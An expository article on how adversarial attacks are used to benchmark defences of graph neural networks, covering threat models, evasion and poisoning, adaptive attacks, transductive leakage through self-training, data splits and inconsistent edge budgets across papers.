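# Adversarial attacks as benchmarks for defences of graph neural networks

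## What attacks on graph neural networks measure

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes, such as scientific papers or bank accounts, joined by edges, such as citations or payments. The model combines each node's features with those of its neighbours and makes its predictions from the result. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), GNNs have become the default for relational data, with uses including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

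Some uses of graph neural networks attract people who want the predictions to be wrong. Spammers add false information to social networks, and fraudsters manipulate reviews. Researchers have responded with defences, which are changes to the graph, the training or the architecture meant to keep predictions correct when someone tampers with the data. They usually judge a defence by attacking it and counting the predictions that remain correct. The usefulness of that count depends at least as much on the attack as on the defence.

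### Node classification and the averaging step

Most of this work concerns node classification, in which a model is given one graph and the classes of a few nodes, and has to predict the classes of the others. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses several citation networks, including Cora, which has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics. The model was trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic, but it also had access to the features and links of all the other papers during training.

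Two matrices hold such a data set. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node (for Cora, a record of which of 1,433 words occur in the paper). The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard GNN and the usual undefended baseline. It computes each layer from the one before:

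$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X$$

Here $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, and $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde d_v$ is the number of links of node $v$, including the self-link. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The product of the first three matrices does the averaging. For a node $v$, this is a weighted sum over $v$ and its neighbours, in which node $u$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}$.

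Suppose a paper has two citation links and each of its neighbours also has two. With self-links, each of these nodes has three links, so the paper and its neighbours each enter the layer's sum with weight 1/3. If an attacker adds a false citation linking the paper to one on another topic, which also had two links, the unrelated paper enters the sum with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 1/4$. The weight of the first paper's own features also falls to 1/4, so the false edge counts as much as they do in this layer. The two original neighbours fall to about 0.29 each.

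The usual GCN has two such layers, so a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a node without changing its features or its edges, as *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) points out. Much of the accuracy also comes from the edges. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that a two-layer GCN classified 80% of nodes correctly, while a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), which ignores edges, classified 56% correctly. An MLP is a useful baseline in robustness tests because changes to edges cannot affect it.

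### What the attacker may do

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, made the first study of deliberate tampering against GCNs, and most later work keeps their basic set-up. The attacker makes a change to the data, the perturbation. A budget $\Delta$ limits its size, usually as a number of edges that the attacker may add or delete. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the attack on edges as a maximisation:

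$$\max_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\, y\big), \qquad \Phi(A) = \{\tilde A : \|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta\}$$

In this formula, $\tilde A$ is the perturbed graph (no longer the matrix with self-links), $f$ is the model under attack, called the victim model, $\theta^*$ are its trained weights, $y$ are the true classes, and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is a loss that the attacker wants to make large. $\|\tilde A - A\|_0$ counts the matrix entries that differ. Each undirected edge fills two entries, so the formula includes a factor of 2.

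The origin of $\theta^*$ separates two sorts of attack. In an evasion attack the weights come from training on the clean graph, and the perturbation arrives afterwards. In a poisoning attack the perturbation comes first and the model learns from the altered data, so that

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X),\, y\big)$$

Poisoning is harder than evasion because every candidate perturbation leads to a different trained model, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another.

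Attacks also differ in aim. A local attack tries to get one chosen node misclassified, and may use a fresh perturbation for each node it is tried on. A global attack makes a single perturbation that should cause errors across the whole test set. (Many papers on graphs use "targeted" for local attacks. In work on images the same word usually means that the attacker wants one particular wrong class.)

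Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model, its weights and the data. A grey-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the model, and so trains a surrogate model and computes the perturbation on that. Applying the perturbation to the victim model makes it a transfer attack. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box attacker as one who has neither the weights nor the labels. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) also uses access to labels to distinguish grey-box from black-box attacks. However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences in general, counts an attacker who has the training data but knows nothing of the model as black-box, so the same attack can be called grey-box or black-box.

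An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. A white-box attacker has the knowledge needed for this, including the model's weights, but running a standard algorithm with its default settings does not make the attack adaptive.

### The main kinds of defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by what they change, and picked seven that together cover most of the ideas in use. Three of the seven repair the graph before or during training. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features overlap too little. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the broad pattern of links and discards the detail. ProGNN learns a new graph together with the model, pushing the graph to be sparse and low-rank, and to connect nodes with similar features.

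Another three change how the network combines information from neighbours. Like Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard filters edges, but it does so again in each layer and reweights the edges it keeps. RGCN represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to features with high variance. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the weighted average with a softened median, so that one outlying neighbour has less influence. The last of the seven, GRAND, changes the training. It makes several copies of the data, each with the features of randomly chosen nodes blanked out, and penalises the model when its predictions differ between copies.

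Some defences were designed by studying a single attack. Nettack (Zügner et al., 2018) tends to add edges between dissimilar nodes, so a defence can delete such edges. Its perturbations also mostly affect the fine detail of the adjacency matrix, so a defence can try a low-rank approximation. Defences built this way should do well against Nettack almost by construction. But an attacker who knows which edges a defence deletes can add only edges it would keep, and a test with plain Nettack doesn't measure how well the defence would resist that.

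### Attacks as upper bounds

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test nodes that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. The quantity of interest is usually another one, worst-case robustness: the adversarial accuracy under the best possible attack within the budget. For a global attack on a set $T$ of test nodes it is

$$R = \min_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \; \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X)_v = y_v\big]$$

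where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. An actual attack produces one graph from $\Phi(A)$. The accuracy on that graph cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them, so it is an upper bound on $R$. A lower bound has to come from somewhere else, namely from certificates. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a prediction, and nodes that are both correct and certified are safe from every attack in $\Phi(A)$. Together:

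$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \text{adversarial accuracy}$$

Suppose an attack leaves 80 of 100 nodes correctly classified, and certificates prove that 30 of them stay correct under any allowed attack. Then the strongest allowed attack would leave between 30 and 80 nodes correct, and a better attack or a better proof would narrow that range. An MLP doesn't use edges, so attacks on edges can't change its predictions, and both bounds equal its ordinary accuracy. However, it is less accurate than a GCN on a clean graph like the one in the comparison above.

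Computing $R$ by exhaustive search is feasible only for very small budgets. If the model is fixed and only one edge can change, it is feasible to try every pair of nodes on a graph of a few thousand nodes. The version of the Cora ML citation graph that Mujkanovic and colleagues use has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, hence about 3.1 million pairs of nodes. A budget of 5% of the edges allows 253 changes, and the number of ways to choose 253 pairs out of 3.1 million has more than 1,100 digits. Random sampling is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Attacks are the better tool because they search for failures deliberately, but every practical attack relies on rules of thumb and searches only a tiny part of the space.

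A successful attack is therefore more conclusive than a failed one. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that, for a single example, a successful attack shows that the model can be fooled there, while a failed attack leaves open whether another would succeed. Low adversarial accuracy proves that a model is weak, provided the attacker kept to the budget and the perturbed nodes still have their original true classes. If adversarial accuracy is high, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak, and we cannot tell which from the number alone.

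Results from Ngo and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell a robust defence from a poorly matched attack. With a budget of one change, six evasion attacks computed on surrogate models made a GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of target nodes on Cora. Against GNNGuard, the same attacks achieved between 7% and 8%. The drop may reflect a large gain in robustness, but the benchmark also includes a deliberately naive attack, which picks edges by the degrees and features of nodes, without optimisation. This attack reached 13% on the GCN, about half the rate of the weakest optimised attack, and 6% on GNNGuard, where optimisation therefore added almost nothing. Perhaps GNNGuard leaves little for any attacker to find, or perhaps perturbations optimised for an undefended model are less effective on a defended one. Ngo and colleagues also adapted one of the attacks to the defended models and report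 only marginal differences, which supports the first explanation, though the evidence comes from a single attack.

### Two attacks, two rankings

The same difficulty affects comparisons between defences. Here is an invented example with 100 test nodes, two defences and two attacks with the same budget. Each entry is the number of nodes that a defence still classifies correctly under an attack.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Lower of the two |
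|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| Defence 2 | 70 | 65 | 65 |

A paper that uses only attack A will rank defence 1 first by ten nodes, while a paper that uses only attack B will rank defence 2 first by the same margin, even though both report their measurements correctly.

An attacker would choose the attack that works better, so the lower number in each row is the right one to use. If the attacks are global, these numbers are upper bounds on the worst-case figures, 55 for defence 1 and 65 for defence 2. A third attack might take defence 2 down to 20 and do nothing more to defence 1, or the reverse. Two upper bounds therefore can't show which defence is better, however far apart they are. But if certificates showed that defence 2 keeps at least 56 nodes whatever the attacker does, that lower bound would prove that it beats defence 1 at this budget.

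With local attacks the position is a little worse. The attacker can now choose the better attack for each node separately, so what counts is how many nodes fall to at least one of the two. Defence 1 loses 20 nodes to attack A and 45 to attack B. If the 20 are all among the 45, it keeps 55 against the combination. If the two groups do not overlap, it loses 65 and keeps 35. The same sum for defence 2 gives anything from 65 down to, again, 35. So the table does not even determine which defence does better against the two attacks it reports. Goodfellow, who recommends combining attacks example by example, describes the extreme case: with $n$ examples and $n$ attacks that each fool a different one, the worst single attack has an error rate of $1/n$, while the combination fools the model every time. (A global attacker cannot mix in this way, having to commit to one graph for all nodes.)

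### How image classification learned this

Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same problem some years earlier. In their field, an attacker changes the pixels of a picture slightly so that the model names the wrong object. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting such pictures. They first used a strong attack that took no account of the detectors, and six of the ten proved significantly less effective than people had believed. They then designed attacks against each detector, and all ten detectors failed.

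One of the ten defences shows how a test that uses only attacks made without regard to a defence can overstate its strength. The defence added an extra output class for manipulated images to a network. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the manipulated images that Carlini and Wagner had made without taking it into account. When they attacked the network with the extra class included, they succeeded every time, and the average distortion they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%.

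Researchers began to test defences against stronger attacks, and new defences appeared to hold. Most of these attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven appeared robust because their gradients were useless to an attacker. Some contained steps with no derivative, others added randomness, and others were so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. Harmful inputs still existed, but the attacks couldn't find them. Using substitutes for the missing gradients, the three researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, and six ended with accuracies below 10%. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples, kept 47% accuracy on a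 standard set of small colour images, and the new attacks did not invalidate the claims made for it, which counted in its favour.

By 2020, researchers proposing a new defence nearly always tested it with their own adaptive attack, but these tests were still inadequate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen recent defences, almost all of them tested in this way, using well-known tools. The researchers behind these defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without asking what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues argue that such evaluations could not have shown that the ideas behind the defences had merit, though they do not conclude that the ideas are worthless. They add that no single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

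Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed defences for GNNs and found that virtually none had faced an adaptive attack. The typical test used perturbations computed on an undefended GCN. Such tests have some justification, because real attackers rarely have the weights of the model they want to fool. For this reason Ngo and colleagues, who want a benchmark for practical conditions, leave attacks crafted to defeat a specific defence outside their focus. Mujkanovic and colleagues also grant that transfer attacks matter for security. Surviving one is decent evidence of robustness to attackers who use that method and do not know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues, however, see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, because a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. It is hard to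 see how a defence with a published paper and public code could stay secret.

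## Choosing the learning setting: which nodes the defence sees in training

The result of a test depends on what the attacker knows about the defence and on which parts of the graph are used to train the defence. In the transductive setting, the training graph contains the test nodes with their features and edges but without their labels, as in Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora. In the inductive setting, the test nodes and their edges are added only after training.

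Most robustness research adopted the transductive setting along with the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. This is a mistake for evasion attacks, because a defence can get a perfect score without learning anything that helps it on new nodes.

### A defence that stores the clean graph

In the transductive setting, a defence sees the clean graph during training, before an evasion attack changes it. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler et al., 2023) describes a simple way to exploit this. The defence stores the clean training graph and, when a perturbed graph comes in, passes the stored graph to any trained GNN $f_\theta$ instead. The predictions are therefore the same as on the clean graph, whatever the attacker did.

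Call the model with the memory $\tilde f_\theta$. Let $\mathcal L_{0/1}$ be the number of test nodes that a model misclassifies on the clean graph, and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ the number it misclassifies under the best attack within the budget. Proposition 1 is

$$\mathcal L_{0/1}(f_\theta) = \mathcal L_{0/1}(\tilde f_\theta) = \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta)$$

The memory does not reduce accuracy on the clean graph, and no attack can lower accuracy below that level. If $f_\theta$ classifies 80% of the test nodes correctly, $\tilde f_\theta$ also classifies 80% correctly under every attack at every budget.

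Proposition 2 concerns adversarial training, which for graphs means attacking the current model at each training step and then training it on the perturbed graph. The aim is to find the weights with the smallest $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$, normally a hard problem. Gosch and colleagues show that the memory solves it. If $\theta^*$ are the weights with the fewest errors on the clean graph, then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta) \le \min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$$

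An attacker can always leave the graph as it is, so no model makes fewer errors under the best attack than on the clean graph. The smallest possible clean error is therefore a lower bound on the error under attack. $\tilde f_{\theta^*}$ reaches this bound, so adversarial training of the same network cannot do better.

A stronger attack would not lower this defence's accuracy, because its adversarial accuracy is already its worst-case robustness, and a certificate would give the same figure. The test is flawed because it contains only the attacker's changes, so the defence loses no accuracy by ignoring every change. If a real graph never changed for legitimate reasons, its owner could keep a copy and would not need a robust model. Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion matters where the data also change naturally. For example, a bank that gains new accounts every day can't classify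 them with last month's graph.

Neither proposition holds in the inductive setting, where the error is averaged over the new nodes and edges that might arrive, and the memory has no clean copy of these to substitute. The memory could still undo changes to edges between two old nodes. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), an attack that searches for perturbations with a genetic algorithm, therefore concentrates its search on edges with at least one end among the nodes under attack.

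### How self-training leaks the test nodes

A defence can benefit from this flaw without storing the graph outright. Self-training, for example, is a common way to use unlabelled nodes. A first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts a class for each of the others. A second model then trains on all nodes, treating these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as real labels. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so before the attack begins, the second model has already learned pseudo-labels for every test node that the first model predicted using the clean edges.

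Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which tested evasion attacks transductively. Most of this literature also used self-training. To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch and colleagues took the method that Kaidi Xu and colleagues had published in 2019 and trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. The adversarial training used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient-based attack, with a budget of 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training added only a little to that gain, and on its own it could make the model less robust. The pattern was the same for other architectures, on Citeseer, and with a training budget of 5%.

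They then pushed the flaw to its limit with a more flexible network, GPRGNN. It first applies an MLP to each node's features, which gives a matrix $H$ of class scores, and then mixes the scores of nearby nodes:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \hat L^k H\right), \qquad \hat L = \tilde D^{-1/2} \tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2}$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. The matrix $\hat L$ is the averaging matrix of the GCN, so $\hat L^k H$ combines information from nodes up to $k$ steps away. The weights $\gamma_k$ are learned, with $K = 10$. If training sets $\gamma_0$ to 1 and the rest to 0, the edges have no effect and the model reduces to an MLP.

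Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on Cora with pseudo-labels, against an attacker who could make as many changes as the graph has edges. The model classified 82.0% of test nodes correctly on the clean graph, and between 80.6% and 81.7% under four different attacks with the same budget at test time. On Citeseer, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 71.0% at worst.

An ordinary MLP with the same 20 training labels per class reached only 58.2% on Cora in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018). GPRGNN could behave like an MLP and still reach 82% because it had memorised which pseudo-label went with which node's features. It was accurate because the first model had used the clean edges to produce those pseudo-labels, and robust because it ignored edges afterwards.

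### Adversarial training, retested inductively

Gosch and colleagues repeated the evaluation with validation and test nodes left out of the training graph. They drew 20 labelled nodes per class for training and 20 for validation, and set aside 10% of all nodes for testing. The remaining nodes served as unlabelled training data. They still allowed self-training because the pseudo-labels no longer covered the test nodes. They used PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack that limits only the total number of changed edges, and LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node. Both attacked the defended model directly, without a surrogate.

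The table gives the percentage of test nodes still classified correctly on Citeseer at a budget of 25%, averaged over three splits. In the last row, training and testing use the same attack.

| Training | GCN, LR-BCD | GCN, PR-BCD | GPRGNN, LR-BCD | GPRGNN, PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45.3 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Self-training | 54.5 | 45.5 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| Self-training and adversarial training | 56.2 | 43.8 | 70.1 | 64.3 |

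Adversarial training did little for the GCN even here. It raised accuracy by 1.7 points against one attack and lowered it by 1.7 against the other, with standard errors about as large. For GPRGNN it added more than six points on top of self-training, with standard errors of four to five points. Clean accuracy did not fall, as the GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD had 73.7%, compared with 72.0% for the normal GCN.

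Self-training still accounts for most of the gain, and this time leakage can't explain it. Some of its benefit in the older experiments may therefore have been real too, but a transductive test can't separate that part from the effect of leakage. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, every training node has a label, so self-training has no unlabelled training nodes to use. Adversarial training still improved robustness in most cases there, which is better evidence that it helps on its own.

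Gosch and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a state-of-the-art defence. Their adversarially trained GPRGNN beats Soft-Median-GDC, which kept 61.5% accuracy against the LR-BCD attack and 52.6% against PR-BCD. However, Soft-Median-GDC did not use self-training, and GPRGNN with self-training but no adversarial training also beats it, by two points against LR-BCD and five against PR-BCD. A fairer comparison would have given both models the same pseudo-labels.

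There is also some evidence that does not depend on the strength of the attacks. Gosch and colleagues computed certificates for a smoothed version of each model, which takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph. With three added edges, 69.1% of predictions were both correct and certified for GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD, and 1.7% for the normal GCN. (These certificates hold with high statistical confidence, and they apply to the vote, not to the original model.)

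The inductive result is much lower than the transductive one but more believable. On Cora, under a PR-BCD attack with a 25% budget, adversarially trained GPRGNN kept 66.3% accuracy in the inductive setting and 81.6% in the transductive one. The training budgets also differed (20% and 100% of the edges, respectively), so the setting may not explain the whole gap.

### When a transductive test makes sense

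This objection does not apply to poisoning, because the defence never sees a clean graph that it could memorise. The task is also realistic, because someone may collect a graph that others have been able to edit, have labels for some of the nodes and want to predict the rest. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) evaluates its defence in this transductive setting, without giving it a clean version of the poisoned items. The defence splits the edges, the training labels or both among many classifiers, depending on what the attacker can poison, and gives each classifier all the data that is not split.

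Poisoning results can also help interpret transductive evasion results. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which is entirely transductive, GNNGuard did almost as well on Cora when trained on the altered graph as when trained on the clean one. The six optimised attacks with one change made it misclassify 7% to 10% of target nodes in poisoning, compared with 7% to 8% in evasion. GNNGuard therefore can't have held up mainly because it had memorised the clean graph.

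The results differ for RUNG, a defence that changes how the network combines neighbours, on Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages. The same six attacks reached at most 2.7% in evasion but between 6% and 21% in poisoning. RUNG may have gained something from training on the clean graph, or poisoning may do damage in training that evasion cannot do. Retraining itself could also explain the gap, because the targets are nodes that the first model got right, and a newly trained model might get some of them wrong without any attack. Retraining on the clean graph and counting those errors would show how much this matters.

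A poisoning test can still leak clean data to the defender in other ways. When the attacker corrupts labels, many evaluations leave the validation labels clean, an assumption that Lingam and colleagues criticised in 2024. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) follows their protocol and calls a clean validation set unrealistic. Its split of Cora ML has 140 training labels and 140 validation labels, so a clean validation set would give the defender as many trustworthy labels as suspect ones. Ngo and colleagues choose every model's hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, on clean data, even for poisoning. A real victim of poisoning couldn't do this, though it probably helps a defence much less than clean labels would.

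*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) prefers evasion tests to poisoning tests for another reason. A two-layer GCN on Cora reached nearly 100% training accuracy even when all the labels were random. A defender may therefore notice nothing wrong when training on a badly corrupted graph, and the attacker's changes need not be small in any meaningful sense. This seems to me to argue more for stricter limits on the poisoning attacker than against poisoning tests, and it does not support transductive evasion tests.

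### How the split affects the result

A data split assigns nodes to training, validation and testing. Shchur and colleagues showed that the choice of split can change both a model's accuracy and its ranking, even without an attack. On the fixed split of Cora that most papers used, the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, beat the GCN by 82.8% to 81.9%. On another random split of the same size, the GCN won by 79.0% to 77.9%. On PubMed, the GCN fell from 79.0% to 69.5% between the two splits. A difference of one or two points between defences on a single split is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

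Some conclusions still hold under random splits. *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data* (2019) repeated its corrupted-graph tests with random splits. Accuracy fell slightly for all methods and one competitor's results became much more variable, but the proposed method still did best overall.

For poisoning, the split also affects the attack. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) examined the changes made by Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann's poisoning attack. When the attacker could change 20% of the edges overall, the rate of change among the training nodes exceeded 100%. *Dealing with the Unevenness*, a later version of that work, reports that such changes shift the distribution of the training set. A poisoned graph computed for one split may therefore be much weaker when the defence trains on different nodes.

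The number of labels also matters. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) attacked label propagation, a method that spreads known labels along edges, and found that more labelled nodes made poisoning less effective on every data set it tested. The remaining correct labels can make up for a few corrupted ones. The share of labelled nodes varies a lot between studies. Twenty labels per class amount to about 5% of the nodes on Cora, while Ngo and colleagues train on 10% and the certificate study above uses 30%.

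Another choice is whether to draw the same number of labelled nodes from each class. Akhondzadeh and colleagues consider this unrealistic and sample without regard to class. Balancing the classes would require knowing them before labelling any nodes. When they attacked an undefended GCN on Cora ML using PR-BCD with a budget of 5%, accuracy was 71.9% in the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, it was 67.9% with equal class counts and 66.5% without. The difference due to class counts is smaller than the variation between splits. Moving to the inductive setting lowered accuracy by about five points when neither split was balanced, even though a plain GCN is not designed to memorise the graph.

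### What to fix and report

For an evasion test, the evaluator should remove the validation and test nodes, with all their edges, before any training starts, and report which unlabelled nodes the defence used in training. If a defence uses self-training, the defences it is compared with should use it too, and the results should include a version of the defence without it. If only a transductive result exists, one check that takes little compute is to train an MLP on the same pseudo-labels. If the MLP matches the defence under attack, the defence's score may come from memorising those labels.

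In a poisoning test, the perturbation has to come before everything the defender does, including choosing hyperparameters. If the attacker can corrupt labels, it should be able to corrupt the validation labels too. The attack needs to be recomputed for each split.

In either learning setting, a report should state how many labelled nodes there were and how the evaluator drew them, and should publish the splits. Ngo and colleagues found that the papers behind Nettack and PGD averaged over five splits but did not release them. Their benchmark uses five public splits on most data sets, with three training runs on each. Every model gets the same splits, which keeps a lucky draw from favouring one defence. A report should also give the variation between runs separately. Shchur and colleagues found that GAT scored below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs on a graph of Amazon products, where its average was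 85.7%. With only a few runs, an evaluator could easily mistake such a failure for the effect of an attack.

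## Setting the budget: how many edges the attacker may change

After choosing the training nodes, the evaluator has to set a budget for how much the attacker may change. A very small budget makes almost any defence look strong, while a very large one makes any model that relies on edges look weak. Papers also measure the budget in different units, and the same percentage can mean very different numbers of edges.

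The budget $\Delta$ is usually the number of edges the attacker may add or delete, so moving a link from one neighbour to another counts as two changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues write this $L_0$ budget as $\|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$, with the 2 because each undirected edge fills two entries of the adjacency matrix. Gosch and colleagues write the bound as $\Delta$ because their attack works only on the upper half of the matrix, where each edge appears once. The two bounds allow the same attacks, but a programmer who applied $2\Delta$ to the upper half alone would accidentally double the attacker's budget.

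### Five changes to two different nodes

For a local attack, the simplest budget is a fixed number of changes per target, say five. The effect of five changes depends on how many neighbours the target has.

Suppose a model gives every node a score of +1 or −1, and classifies a node by the sign of the plain average over the node and its neighbours. The target and its two neighbours all score +1, and each node that the attacker links to it scores −1. After $k$ insertions the average is

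$$\frac{3-k}{3+k}$$

If a node and its two neighbours all score +1, inserting three neighbours that score −1 makes the average zero, and inserting four makes it negative. If the node has ten neighbours scoring +1, the average after $k$ insertions is $(11-k)/(11+k)$, so the attacker needs twelve. In general, the attacker needs $d+2$ changes to flip the sign for a node with $d$ such neighbours. Deletions don't reduce this number, since removing a +1 neighbour lowers the sum by one, just as adding a −1 neighbour does.

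With a budget of five, the node with two neighbours ends at −0.25 and is misclassified, though four changes would have been enough. The node with ten neighbours ends at +0.375. Five changes are far too few to flip it, so its survival shows only that the model averages. If every node had a unanimous neighbourhood like these, the adversarial accuracy at a budget of five would be the share of nodes with more than three neighbours.

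A GCN complicates the count because it gives more weight to neighbours with few links. If each neighbour of the ten-neighbour node has ten links, and the attacker connects the node to others that had only one link before the attack, six insertions are enough under single-layer GCN weights, instead of twelve. The number of neighbours is therefore only a rough guide to how many changes a node can withstand.

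A relative budget allows changes to each target in proportion to its degree, the number of neighbours it has. Mujkanovic and colleagues use relative budgets of up to 200%. At 70%, for example, the attacker can make seven changes to a node with ten neighbours. In their experiments, the success rate of local attacks was independent of degree when the budget was relative, but not otherwise. At 100%, the attacks could cause the same fraction of nodes to be misclassified among those with one neighbour (one change) as among those with five (five changes).

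That result is a good reason to prefer relative budgets when the targets have mixed degrees, though it is an empirical regularity that plain averaging doesn't quite reproduce. In the example above, the node with two neighbours needs a budget of 200% of its degree and the node with ten needs 120%, because a node's own score counts for more when it has few neighbours. Relative budgets also have a rounding problem at low degrees. For a node with one neighbour, a 50% budget rounds either to no changes or to one, which is enough to cut the node off from that neighbour.

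An absolute budget may still be the right choice if it matches what the attacker pays. Someone who buys fake followers, for example, pays per follower, whoever the target is. But a defence may then score highly only because the targets were well connected.

### Percentages of the whole graph

A global attack makes one perturbation for all test nodes. Its budget is usually a percentage of the edges, and the attacker can make the changes anywhere in the graph. Gosch and colleagues write that on Cora-ML, 5% corresponds to 798 changes, while the average degree is 5.68 and most nodes have fewer than three neighbours. The attacker could therefore replace the entire neighbourhoods of many nodes within a budget that sounds small.

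The figure of 798 changes for a 5% budget almost certainly comes from counting each undirected edge twice. If 798 is 5%, the total is about 15,960. Since every edge adds to the degree of two nodes, an average degree of 5.68 implies a graph of about 5,620 nodes if that total counts each edge once, or about 2,810 if it counts each edge twice. Gosch and colleagues use the connected part of Cora-ML, which is usually reported as having 2,810 nodes. When each edge is counted once, 5% of the edges is 399 changes, and 798 is 10%.

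Their experiments use yet another number. There the budget is

$$\Delta = \Big\lfloor \epsilon \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{A}} d_u \Big\rfloor$$

where $\epsilon$ is the stated percentage, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of nodes under attack, $d_u$ is the degree of node $u$, and the brackets mean rounding down. The factor of one half means that this formula counts each edge once. The sum runs only over the attacked nodes, which in the inductive tests are 10% of the graph. So 5% comes to about 40 changes, a twentieth of 798.

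Akhondzadeh and colleagues set the budget as a percentage of all edges that touch an attacked node. When the test nodes are a small random sample, this allows nearly twice as many changes as the formula above. Mujkanovic and colleagues use a percentage of all edges in the data set, and their version of Cora ML is smaller. The table shows how many changes a 5% budget allows under each convention. The last two rows assume that 10% of nodes are under attack and that these nodes have average degree.

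| What the 5% is a share of | Edge changes allowed |
|---|---|
| All edges, counted twice (Cora-ML with 2,810 nodes) | 798 |
| All edges, counted once (same graph) | 399 |
| All edges, counted once (Cora ML with 2,485 nodes) | 253 |
| Edges touching the attacked nodes (2,810 nodes) | about 76 |
| Half the summed degrees of the attacked nodes (2,810 nodes) | about 40 |

Two papers that both test defences "at 5% on Cora ML" may use budgets that differ by a factor of ten or more. Comparisons within a paper are still fair as long as every defence faces the same number of edge changes. Even within a paper, though, the stated formula may not match the budget used. Akhondzadeh and colleagues state their limit as a sum over the whole symmetric matrix, in which each change appears twice, but their algorithm stores each perturbation as a list with one entry per changed edge. Taken literally, the formula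 allows half as many changes as the algorithm makes. It is safest to report the number of undirected edges that the attacker changed.

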